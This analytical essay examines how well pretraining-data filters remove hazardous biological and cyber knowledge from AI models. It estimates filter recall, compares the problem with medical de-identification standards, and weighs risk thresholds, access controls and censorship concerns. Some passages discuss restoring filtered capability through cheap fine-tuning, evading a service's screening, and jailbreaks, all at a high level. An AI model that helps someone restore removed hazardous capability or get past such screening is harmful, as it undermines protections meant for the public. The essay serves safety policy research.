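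In principle, a sufficiently capable model could rediscover today's hazardous knowledge from ordinary science, as people first did, but people also ran experiments. General principles can often narrow a problem to a few plausible options, and then only an experiment shows which one works. Filtering out published results removes the record of those experiments, which reasoning can't fully replace. A filtered model might therefore suggest plausible approaches but be unable to identify the ones that fail. Someone with a laboratory could test the suggestions, but that takes time, money and skill that a published answer would have saved.

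The 2026 evidence is indirect. Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered protein model further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the model's original gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of tests. However, the unfiltered model also improved when it received the same training. The filtered model was still 0.091 behind it, compared with about 0.116 at the start, so most of the disadvantage remained.

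Image models show a stronger effect. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained on no images flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe images 13% to 23% of the time. This persisted after the researchers removed every training image that any of several classifiers flagged, so missed images don't seem to be the cause. The models presumably combined harmless elements into unsafe images. Further training on only safe images made the problem worse, whereas harmless text had no such effect on the O'Brien models. These results probably overstate how easily a language model could reconstruct hazardous knowledge, because a technical procedure has to work, while an unsafe image only has to look a certain way.

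Of the three routes, inference is the most like identifying a patient from indirect details, because facts that are harmless separately become revealing together. Benitez and Malin could estimate the risk of identification from a census. No comparable source lists the combinations of permitted facts that lead to a hazardous one, so a developer has to test for them. For example, a filtered and an unfiltered model could reason at length about the same proxy questions, with experts marking in advance which answers follow from general biology and which only an experiment could have revealed. If the filtered model matched the unfiltered one only on the answers that follow from general biology, the filter would still be withholding the experimental results. The language models in the filtering experiments so far, with at most 6.9 billion weights, were too small to make this test convincing.

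## What share of hazardous knowledge can a filter be expected to remove?

A good filter can probably keep a model from learning between 40% and nearly all of the specialist details that appear in only a few papers. For science that thousands of documents repeat, the share is between none and half, and probably close to none. For material in languages or formats that the filter's developers never tested, the share could range from none to about three-quarters. These ranges come from a simple calculation that uses guesses for several of its inputs.

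The calculation counts facts instead of documents. A fact counts as removed if the model would have learned it from the full corpus but doesn't learn it from the filtered one. The calculation covers only what a model can answer from memory, so it leaves out search tools and further training, both of which can restore the knowledge.

### How many copies survive

Suppose that k documents in the corpus state a fact, the filter has a recall of r, and it misses each document independently of the others. Then:

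expected copies left = k(1 − r)

chance that no copy is left = rᵏ

A filter with 98% recall misses one of 50 copies on average, and the chance that it misses none is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. At 90% recall, it misses five on average, and the chance that it misses none falls to 0.5%.

A model may need several copies before it learns a fact. If it needs at least m, the filter succeeds whenever fewer than m remain. The chance of this is the sum, for every i from 0 to m − 1, of:

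C(k, i) × (1 − r)ⁱ × rᵏ⁻ⁱ

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of k. The last column of the table uses a minimum of ten.

| Copies in the corpus | Recall | Expected copies left | Chance that none is left | Chance that fewer than 10 are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 0.4 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 98% | 1 | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 98% |
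| 500 | 98% | 10 | 0.004% | 46% |
| 500 | 90% | 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

For some facts, whether a filter prevents learning depends on the minimum number of copies a model needs. If a fact has 50 copies in the training data and the filter has 90% recall, at least one copy almost always survives, but a model that needs ten would fail to learn the fact 98% of the time.

If a fact has k copies in the unfiltered data, a filter needs a recall above 1 − m/k to leave fewer than m copies on average. With a minimum of m = 10, recall must exceed 50% for a fact with 20 copies, 98% for one with 500 and 99.98% for one with 50,000. Whether a given recall is high enough therefore depends on how many copies of the fact the data contains.

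### When copies survive together

A filter will usually catch or miss near-identical documents together, so its misses aren't independent. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), copies of a passage in Dolma 3, a public training corpus, often come from near-identical documents next to each other.

Suppose the 50 copies of a fact consist of five sets of ten near-identical documents, and the filter keeps or deletes each set as a whole. At 98% recall, one copy still remains on average. But the chance that ten or more remain is about 10%, compared with one in 20 million if the filter missed each copy independently.

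In the most extreme case, the filter catches either every copy of a fact or none. The share of facts it removes then equals its recall, however many copies there are.

Near-identical copies probably also teach a model less than separate accounts do. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence did much worse on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with something else. Ten surviving duplicates may therefore teach a model only as much as a few independent documents. Developers also delete many duplicates, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their web pages, but documents that state the same fact in different words remain.

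### How many copies a model needs

The most useful figures come from Lu and Zhang's *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026). They inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, for a total of a billion tokens, and varied how often each person appeared. Their model, which had about 42 million weights, rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. The share of facts it could recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures, so a fixed minimum is a simplification.

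Training methods also affect how many exposures a model needs to recall a fact. When Lu and Zhang used less precise arithmetic, which takes less compute, the model needed about 52% more exposures to recall the same share of facts, although its loss on ordinary web text was only 2% higher. Rare facts contribute little to loss, so a developer who judges a filter by loss alone may not notice a change in how well the model recalls them.

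Larger models probably need fewer copies of a fact to learn it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights to list scholarly references on 24 topics, and scored the references' accuracy from 0 to 1. Within the Llama family, a tenfold increase in weights raised the score by about 0.22. Across all the model families, a tenfold increase in the number of published works on a topic raised it by only about 0.08. These results suggest that size can compensate for scarce training text, but they can't give the minimum number of copies a model needs, because the study counted works on a topic rather than copies of a fact.

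*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two of the leading models at the time, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored facts about obscure subjects than about popular ones. This doesn't prove that they can learn a fact from one or two documents, because even an obscure Wikipedia article may have many copies online.

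The same study suggests that some tests overstate what a filter removes. The two leading models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when they had to answer immediately. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The models in the O'Brien experiment answered without reasoning, so they may have stored some of the knowledge they seemed to lack.

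A single document can sometimes have an effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a finished model with 8 billion weights further on 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Some of the 8% could be chance, and a model learns more easily from a short course of training on a few facts than from one document among hundreds of millions. Still, *LMEnt* also found that a model with a billion weights learned some facts it had seen ten times or fewer. The estimate below therefore uses a minimum of ten documents per fact for small models and two for large ones.

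### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on papers like those used to build the filter | 98% | Measured by O'Brien and colleagues |
| Recall on papers with less familiar vocabulary | 90% | Assumed |
| Recall on unfamiliar kinds of document | 46% to 78% | Borrowed from clinical tests on veterans' notes |
| Recall in a language the filter can't process | 0% | Assumed |
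| Copies of a specialist detail | 20 | Assumed |
| Copies of a textbook fact | 5,000 to 50,000 | Assumed |
| Copies that a small model needs | 10 to 100 | Measured by Lu and Zhang on invented biographies |
| Copies that a large model needs | 2 | Assumed |
| How misses are related | Independent for papers and textbooks, all together for unfamiliar material | Assumed |

Six of the nine inputs are assumptions. Anyone who disagrees with one can put in another value and repeat the calculation.

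### Specialist detail in a few papers

The O'Brien blocklist had a recall of 98% on scientific papers. If 20 documents, most of them scientific papers, describe a laboratory detail, a filter with that recall will almost always prevent a model from learning the detail when learning it takes ten copies, and will do so about 94% of the time when it takes two.

If recall is 90%, the filter still almost always succeeds against the model that needs ten copies, but it succeeds only 39% of the time against the model that needs two. The number of copies a model needs affects the success rate most. If a model needs at least ten, the filter works about equally well at 90% and 98% recall.

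If a model could learn from a single copy, it would fall outside this range, and the filter would succeed between 12% and 67% of the time. Nobody has tested whether the largest current models can learn a technical detail from one document in a full pretraining run.

Larger corpora also make the problem harder. Reflection AI's Beam trained on over 40 times as many tokens as the O'Brien models. If the number of copies grew in proportion, 20 would become more than 800, and a filter with 98% recall would miss about 17. The real increase is probably smaller, because a corpus that already has every original paper on a subject can't gain more of them, though it can gain more reviews, forum posts and lecture notes that repeat their findings.

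### Widely repeated textbook science

A basic fact about how viruses copy themselves might appear in 5,000 to 50,000 documents. A filter with 98% recall would leave between 100 and 1,000 of them. A model that needs only ten documents to learn the fact would learn it in every case. The filter has a real chance of preventing this only if the fact appears in 5,000 documents and the model needs 100, and even then it succeeds about half the time. The filter's chance of success therefore ranges from zero to about half, depending mainly on how many documents contain the fact.

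A count of the documents that state a fact may understate how many documents help a model learn it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) worked with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training text and many intermediate versions. The researchers chose simple facts that a model had just learned, such as which city is a country's capital. They went back to an earlier version of the model, replaced the relevant documents in the next stretch of training text, and repeated that part of the training.

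Nadkarni and colleagues first replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The models did worse, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the models from learning the facts at all, but it meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

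The models had already trained on earlier text, which presumably contained other copies of the facts, so the experiment didn't test a filter applied from the start. The result still suggests that documents can help a model learn a fact without stating it in full. In another test, the team used a keyword search to find documents relevant to exam questions, many of them about science, and replaced the best matches. The models lost 22% to 66% of their accuracy above the same kind of baseline, depending on the exam and the model.

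Developers usually don't want to remove textbook science. The O'Brien filter included a classifier partly to keep ordinary biology that the blocklist had flagged. Removing only a small share of textbook science is a failure only if the developer considers it hazardous, or if a model could use it to work out something hazardous.

### Languages and formats the filter never saw

The independence assumption makes little sense for a document type that the filter can't handle. If the filter misses one scanned laboratory manual because the scanning software garbled the technical terms, it will probably miss other scanned manuals for the same reason. The share of facts removed is then roughly the filter's recall on that kind of document.

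Nobody has measured this recall for a hazardous-knowledge filter. The nearest evidence is the test in which five de-identification systems found 46% to 78% of the identifiers in an unfamiliar set of veterans' notes. An English filter applied to another language could have recall close to zero, although a blocklist might still match gene and species names that are written the same in both. The share of hazardous knowledge a filter can be expected to remove therefore ranges from none to 78%, depending almost entirely on recall.

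Testing a filter only in English could make it look much more effective than it is. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* measured how much a document in one language helps a model answer questions in another. In a model with 360 million weights trained on English and Arabic, one exposure in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as one in the same language. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion weights.

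At these rates, 1,000 missed Arabic documents would help the small model answer in English about as much as nine English documents would, which is below the minimum of ten. They would help the larger model as much as 59 English documents would. English tests could therefore miss the knowledge in the small model, but probably not in the larger one.

Knowledge may transfer more easily between related languages. The researchers also trained models on English together with an exact copy of English in which every token had a different number. The models transferred nothing between the two. But when the two versions of each token shared half of their internal representation, an exposure in one was worth 83% of an exposure in the other. Spanish and English share many words and word fragments, so knowledge might pass between them more easily than between Arabic and English. Missed Spanish documents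 would then do more harm to an English filter's results than missed Arabic ones.

### Comparing the estimate with trained models

The WMDP questions mostly concern specialist details, so the results of the O'Brien experiment should fall within the first range, 40% to nearly 100%. O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of their two filters in the two phases of training. Depending on the combination, the filters removed 35% to 50% of the above-chance accuracy on the robust questions, and 84% to 100% on the cloze test. These results roughly fit the estimate, but most results would fit so wide a range. Chen and colleagues' filter removed 33% of above-chance accuracy, slightly less than the estimate's lower end.

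The four combinations produced similar scores even though some deleted nearly twice as many documents in the final phase as others. This could mean that the documents they missed taught the models very little. But the scores would also be similar if the models learned something from documents with fewer than two blocklisted terms, because all four combinations started with the same blocklist and let those documents through.

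### Testing the clinical comparison

The estimate borrows one number from hospitals, but the wider comparison rests on several premises, and some hold up better than others.

The most reliable premise is that software loses recall on unfamiliar material. Filters and de-identification systems both depend on word lists and labelled examples, so new vocabulary and formats affect them in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on scientific papers may struggle with other forms, such as news articles and exam questions. The size of the loss is less certain, because part of the drop in recall on the veterans' notes came from a broader definition of an identifier.

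Another premise of the comparison is that a single miss can do the damage. This is true of a patient's full name, but a model may learn nothing from one leaked copy of a technical fact. A recall of 90% would be worryingly low for a hospital, but it would leave only about two copies of a fact that appears 20 times, too few for a small model to learn it. In this respect, the comparison understates how well filters can work.

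The hospital comparison also overstates the harm of high recall. A hospital has to return a readable note, but a developer can discard the whole document, and the strong O'Brien filter did so with little loss on general tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow kinds of behaviour, which is another reason to delete generously. Doing so reduces a model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences, where tests have been least thorough.

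The comparison understates how hard it is to define the target, because hospitals have a legal list and filter developers don't. In the earlier example of two biologists, the filter removed only a quarter of the documents they disputed. If 20 disputed documents stated the same fact, about 15 would remain, and even a small model would probably learn the fact from them. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which biologist is right.

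A pretraining corpus is also too large for people to review. Human reviewers can catch some of what a hospital's software misses, but a filter's recall is limited to what software can achieve alone.

The last premise is that harmless leftovers can combine into something harmful. This is true of patient records and may be true of training data, since a model might infer removed knowledge from the science that a filter leaves in. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of it, so even a filter that removed all the hazardous knowledge could leave some of the ability. None of the three ranges accounts for this, and all three are too high if models can infer much of what a filter removes.

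### Should the comparison be dropped?

There is a good case against using recall figures from hospital de-identification to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a filter removes, because they might make a guess look like evidence. The figures come from only 225 notes. De-identification changes text that people read, while filtering changes a model through weeks or months of training, which the clinical results don't cover. Researchers can also measure a filter's effect directly by training one model with it and one without.

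Removing all clinical input to meet this objection would change only the range for unfamiliar material, which would widen from 0–78% to 0–100%. The ranges for specialist detail and textbook science would stay the same, because they depend on filtering experiments, learning experiments and stated assumptions.

For that material, the clinical evidence is still useful. The direct experiments used English text, and the recall tests used mostly scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so they don't show how filters perform on other material. Hospitals have repeatedly moved similar software to new kinds of document, and its recall fell substantially in the tests described earlier. This is a good reason to expect filters' recall to fall too, but a weak basis for predicting by how much. Instead of borrowing the clinical figure, a developer could measure recall directly by running the planted-document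 test on unfamiliar formats and languages.

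## What residual risk should count as acceptable?

A pretraining filter is best judged by what a determined person could do with the finished model, which depends heavily on whether the developer publishes the weights. Privacy regulators similarly accept a small risk of re-identification in health records, but are stricter about data that anyone can download. AI laws mostly leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and none of the main ones specifies how much hazardous knowledge a filter must remove.

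### How privacy regulators set a limit

Safe Harbor is the easier of HIPAA's two methods to check because it uses a fixed list of identifiers. But the list isn't adapted to the particular data. Suppose a hospital shares records from a trial in one small town. Someone who knows that a neighbour took part, and in what year the neighbour was born, might find the neighbour's record even though the hospital removed everything on the list.

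Under the other method, expert determination, a qualified person must find a "very small" risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, according to the rule's wording in the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019). The expert must also document the analysis. The official guidance sets no numerical threshold for "very small", according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*. It does warn that an expert may need to reassess the risk as technology and the available information change.

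The European Medicines Agency gives a numerical limit for acceptable privacy risk. When a company applies to sell a new medicine in the European Union, the agency publishes the company's clinical trial reports, which can include details about individual patients. It advises companies to keep the probability of re-identifying a patient at or below 0.09. If n people share the same indirect identifiers, the chance of picking the right one is 1/n, so a limit of 0.09 means that each patient should share those identifiers with about ten others.

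The limit applies to the patient at greatest risk. Suppose a report covers 1,001 patients, of whom 1,000 fall into groups of 100 with matching details and one has a combination of details that nobody shares. The average risk is about 1%, but the report fails because anyone who looks for the unique patient will identify them. Averages are a poor guide for published data because an attacker who only wants to embarrass the company can choose the easiest target. A filter with high average recall can fail in the same way if it removes most hazardous techniques but leaves one untouched.

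The 0.09 threshold is only advice, and it covers only one kind of document. A company can choose another if it justifies the choice. The European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) confirm that Health Canada encourages the same figure for the trial reports it publishes. The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) states that the European policy has covered all new marketing applications and major extensions of existing ones since May 2025, but not generic medicines.

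British regulators recommend a "motivated intruder" test, in which someone without specialist knowledge spends a limited time trying to identify the people in a data set. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, ran such a test on the report of a trial of eye drops for diabetic patients having cataract surgery. One team anonymised the report by blurring or removing details until the upper 95% confidence limit of the estimated risk was no higher than 0.09. It estimated the risk from the recall of its software and the sizes of the groups of similar patients. A separate team then tried to identify the 500 American patients, using sources such as social media, death records and voter lists.

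The attackers found six suspected matches, spending an average of 24.2 hours on each, and had little confidence in any of them. In earlier studies, about 23% of suspected matches were correct. At that rate, one or two of the six would be correct, or about 0.3% of the patients. However, nobody checked the matches, and Branson and colleagues included employees of the drug company and of the firm that had anonymised the report. The test also predates language models that can search the web. Wen and Li found that such models could identify many people from interviews without names.

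Under EU law, data is personal if anyone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. The European Medicines Agency (2025) recommended two court cases as guides to this test. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's highest court held that a visitor's changing internet address can be personal data for a website that has a legal way to find out whose it is. The address would not be personal data, the court added, if identification were illegal or took so much time, money and labour that the risk was insignificant. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the court held that coded records are not always personal data for every recipient, because a recipient without the key may have no realistic way to identify anyone.

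None of these standards requires zero risk, because a record that could never identify anyone would usually be too vague to be useful. The US health department considers neither of HIPAA's methods completely failsafe, according to Health Information & the Law's *New Guidance from HHS Office of Civil Rights on De-Identifying Patient Information*. The European Medicines Agency expects companies to keep the names of side effects in accounts of individual patients, unless a side effect is so unusual that it could identify the patient.

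### How access controls share the burden

If only approved researchers can see the data, a hospital can count the controls on those researchers as part of the protection. For a deliberate attack:

risk = chance that someone tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose each patient's record looks like only two others, so an attempt to identify a patient would succeed a third of the time. That is far above the 0.09 limit, so the hospital couldn't publish the records. If contracts, audits and secure computers lower the chance of an attempt to 10%, the risk falls to about 3%. The hospital can then share more detailed records than it could publish, although it must also consider data breaches and researchers who happen to recognise someone.

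A contract does little to reduce risk if anyone can accept it. The terms of use for published clinical trial reports forbid re-identifying participants, but the European Medicines Agency tells companies to calculate the risk of re-identification as if no mitigating controls existed. By the same reasoning, a licence that forbids misuse does very little to make published model weights safer.

Some researchers want similar tiers of access for biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review of safeguards, calls access control the most consequential safeguard for biological models, because it determines whether a developer can enforce any of the others. A model of protein sequences can't refuse a dangerous request, because it has no representation of the user's intent. The review describes levels of access ranging from open weights, through access for vetted researchers, to models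 available only through an online service.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions chatbots refuse, sorts the subject matter into tiers. It recommends removing the most restricted tier from pretraining data and refusing questions about it from everyone except researchers who are checking the filter. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get answers in a second tier, and everyone could get answers to ordinary questions. Other fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has done so systematically for AI and biosecurity.

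Another proposal, from *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), is to control data before any developer trains on it. Its "Biosecurity Data Levels" would place tighter controls on more hazardous data. Sensitive data would stay in trusted research environments, like those that hold British health records. Researchers would work inside, and reviewers would check what they took out. These environments work at scale for other research, but not yet for large AI training runs. A trained model would also be harder to check than a table of results, because its weights might contain the knowledge that reviewers wanted to keep inside. The controls would not protect data that is already public, such as the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their filtered protein models.

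### What AI rules and company policies require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how they can comply. It mentions filtering training data as a possible safeguard and lets each developer define which risks are acceptable. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a minimum recall for filters or lists the subjects they must remove.

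In October 2026, China proposed controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The draft controls apply to what the technology can do, not to what its developer left out of the training data.

Company policies also tend to set thresholds by how much a model could help someone cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, also without proof that the model was dangerous. Under such a policy, a filter matters only if it changes what the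 model can do, and the developer has to show that it does.

### Five possible standards

To compare possible standards, suppose one developer publishes the weights of the strongly filtered O'Brien model, and another offers the same model only through an online service that identifies users, screens requests and keeps records.

| Standard | Published weights | Monitored service |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 95% | Passes on scientific papers, unknown for other text | Same result |
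| Removal of listed categories | Passes if the filter targeted every category | Same result |
| Expert judgement that the risk is very small | Depends on what anyone in the world could do with the weights | Depends on the users and the screening |
| No more capable than a model never exposed to the target | Near guessing on one test, unclear on another; needs retesting after adversarial fine-tuning | Needs testing with the service's search tools and screening switched on |
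| High cost of restoring the capability | About $50 of computing for the longest attack tried, plus perhaps tens of thousands of dollars for training text | Cost of evading the screening or stealing the weights, which nobody has measured |

A minimum recall sets the same standard in both cases, although published weights are much riskier. Developers can also meet it easily by choosing convenient test documents or defining the target narrowly. The earlier estimates suggest that 98% recall may be enough for a detail that appears in 20 documents but far too low for one that appears in 500. Developers can use recall to compare two versions of a filter, but they learn little about the finished model from knowing that its filter met a fixed minimum.

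A list of categories would work like Safe Harbor. An auditor could check whether a developer had tried to remove each category, and a small company could comply without hiring weapons experts. But the name of a category, such as "dual-use virology", doesn't specify which documents belong to it. A list would also go out of date as researchers discovered new techniques.

Experts can take account of who will use the model, so they could reasonably approve the monitored service and reject the published weights. But their judgements are hard to reproduce. Branson and colleagues report that 61% of the sets of trial documents published in Europe relied on qualitative ratings such as "low risk", and 10% on calculated probabilities. Companies had no accepted method for the qualitative ratings, so each invented its own. They must now justify a qualitative approach. Experts on AI risk would also be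 free to invent their own methods, and many of them would work for the developer.

Comparing the filtered model with one that never saw the target material measures the result of filtering, which is closer to what matters. But only a perfect filter could produce that second model. A developer could approximate it by training a small model on a corpus that excludes far more than the target, such as all of biology. If the filtered model knew more about the target than this one, the extra knowledge might come from documents the filter missed or from legitimate biology, and the developer couldn't tell which from the scores.

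Small differences are also hard to measure. On the 868 robust questions in the O'Brien tests, two equally knowledgeable models could differ by about 4.5 percentage points by chance. To show that two models were within one point of each other, a developer would need roughly 17,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same ones. This standard could also become too lenient as models improve. If a very capable model can work out hazardous knowledge from permitted science, it can be dangerous without ever having seen the target, so matching it would not show that another model is safe.

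The cost of restoring the capability matters most for published weights. If a developer sets a minimum cost of, say, $100,000, testing can only show that the attacks someone tried cost more than that. A cheaper attack may appear after release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. The minimum should also depend on the attacker's alternatives, since someone who could hire a knowledgeable person for $50,000 would have little reason to spend $100,000 restoring a model.

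For published weights, the most informative standard would combine the last two. A team without weapons expertise would get a fixed budget, public documents and several weeks to try to restore the model's hazardous knowledge, much like the intruders in a privacy test. The developer would compare what the team could do with the restored model to what a similar team could do without it. Following the European Medicines Agency's example, the developer would report the worst result for any category of hazard instead of the average. For a monitored service, the team would attack the whole service, including its screening. Recall and category lists could still help a developer find out why a model failed. Experts would still have to decide how much help from a model is too much.

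### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of a model is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with public information and other models. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already available to everyone, filtering a new one adds very little protection. Reflection AI put its Beam model in its lowest risk category on similar grounds.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has applied this idea to a filtered model. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, after removing cyber-related data from both the pretraining corpus and the practice tasks used in later training. Moonshot told reporters that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, about nine-tenths of the 90.5% scored by a similar version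 without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor.

Whether a release adds risk depends on what it is compared with. Government testers compared an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, with other models, including closed American ones whose safeguards they had switched off. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 failed all 41 tasks that involved taking control of part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. K3 did not exceed the capabilities of those models. But it scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for another model, GLM-5.2, so it may have let people do more with downloaded weights than they could before.

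For published weights, the second comparison is more relevant, because the public can't normally use closed models with their safeguards off. A developer that compares its open model with the strongest closed one could release a model far more dangerous than any the public can already use freely, and still say it had not extended the frontier.

A marginal standard can also weaken over time. Suppose every developer may release a model that scores up to two points higher than the best public one on a test of hazardous ability. After ten such releases, the best public score could rise by 20 points without anyone breaking the rule. Regulators could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date or by adding an absolute limit on scores.

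### Why mass harm needs a lower limit

A rate of failure that is tolerable when each failure harms one patient may be far too high when a single failure could harm a million people. The usual way to compare them is by expected loss:

expected loss = probability of harm × number of people harmed

| Case | Probability | People harmed | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient at the European Medicines Agency's limit | 9% | 1 | 0.09 |
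| Mass harm at the same probability | 9% | 1,000,000 | 90,000 |
| Mass harm with the same expected loss as one patient | 9 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.09 |

The table makes the filter look better than it should, because it treats the exposure of a medical record as equal to the harm to each victim of an attack. A hospital that exposes a few patients' records can also notice the mistake, compensate the patients and change its methods before the next release, while a developer may not get the chance to correct its mistake after a catastrophe.

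The number of people who might try to misuse a model matters too. Suppose a million people download a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause mass harm. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one person succeeds is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A monitored service can exclude some of these people and stop others after a suspicious request, so the same filter leaves less risk than it would if the model were downloadable.

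A serious objection is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. There is no record of past attacks from which to calculate a rate, and testing can't supply one because, by the rule of three, testers would need three million failed attempts to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million succeeds. Two reasonable experts could give probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand, and their expected losses would differ by the same factor. A precise limit such as 9 in 100 million would give a false impression of accuracy.

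Privacy regulators' limit of 0.09 applies to the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a company publishing a trial report doesn't have to guess how many people will try. A standard for published weights could similarly be based on how much the model would help a determined person with a certain budget, on the assumption that such a person will attack it. Somebody would still have to choose the budget and decide how much help is acceptable, but testers can measure the help.

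Developers can also calculate how much a filter must reduce risk to be worth its cost. Suppose a stricter filter costs $10 million in computing and lost usefulness, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The filter is worth having if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000. People who disagree about the total risk might still agree on whether a particular filter lowers it by that much. If someone can restore the capability for $50, the filter may not lower the risk enough, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The size of the harm is therefore a reason to demand effective protection, which could mean keeping the weights private instead of filtering more strictly.

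### The case against ever stricter filters

The same knowledge that helps an attacker can help a doctor or a defender. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses spread, and existing tests of filters don't show how much of that knowledge is lost. *BioTIER* notes that a chatbot hinders legitimate scientists whenever it refuses a harmless question. A model that lacks the knowledge hinders them in a similar way, and changing its instructions won't restore the missing answer.

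In computer security, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and repair their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A filter that removed everything about software flaws would weaken these organisations' defences. A small hospital with old computers probably could not afford to train the knowledge back in, though well-funded attackers probably could.

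One reply is that developers can remove specialist details and keep the broader science. Doctors rarely need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the few researchers who do could use a separate model or database under supervision. This works well for a monitored service but less well for published weights, because a developer can't give a vaccine laboratory more knowledge without giving it to everyone who downloads the model.

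Developers also need a rule for when to stop making a filter stricter. They could stop when a further step no longer measurably reduces what the model can do with hazardous material. On the robust questions, the O'Brien team's strong filter did no better than its weak one, so those results don't justify losing useful biology to the extra deletions. More sensitive tests might show a benefit.

A political objection is that filters built for safety can also serve censors. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods developers use to control models work equally well for any purpose. They rate pretraining filtering as the most expensive of these methods and the deepest in effect. They also mention the view that jailbreaks protect freedom, as tools for evading internet censorship do. However, a jailbreak can't recover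 what a filter kept out, so the durability that makes filtering useful for safety would also appeal to a censor.

They give evidence that this has begun. A 2024 newspaper investigation they cite reported that Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's official newspaper has created a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship can also spread without anyone filtering a corpus. Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the government has already censored so much of the available text in that script.

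Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop, and they discuss several replies to their argument. Governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. Constitutions and courts limit what democratic governments can order developers to remove, although in the United States free speech rights may also protect a company that slants its own model. The Chinese companies were already using keyword lists, a much older technique than the classifiers in recent safety research. But better classifiers could let a censor remove viewpoints as well as words, so the research probably does add to what censors can do.

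Political ideas are also a very different target from laboratory methods, and a developer can filter one without the other, though the boundary is less clean in practice. For example, the O'Brien filters mistakenly deleted articles on the effects of COVID-19, a subject of intense political debate. Outsiders can't discover such mistakes, or deliberate censorship, if a developer doesn't say what it filtered.

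Ball and Hackemann therefore call for independent audits, tests for missing information and competition between models. They point out that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose their training methods and data to the authorities, but this doesn't help if the authorities themselves want the censorship. If developers published the categories that a filter targets, with samples of harmless text it deleted by mistake, anyone could check the filter, and attackers would learn little they could use.

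If the law requires developers to remove everything on a list, a government can add a political subject to the list without showing that the text endangers anyone. A standard based on measured capability is harder to abuse, because the government would have to name a dangerous task and show that the model helps people do it.
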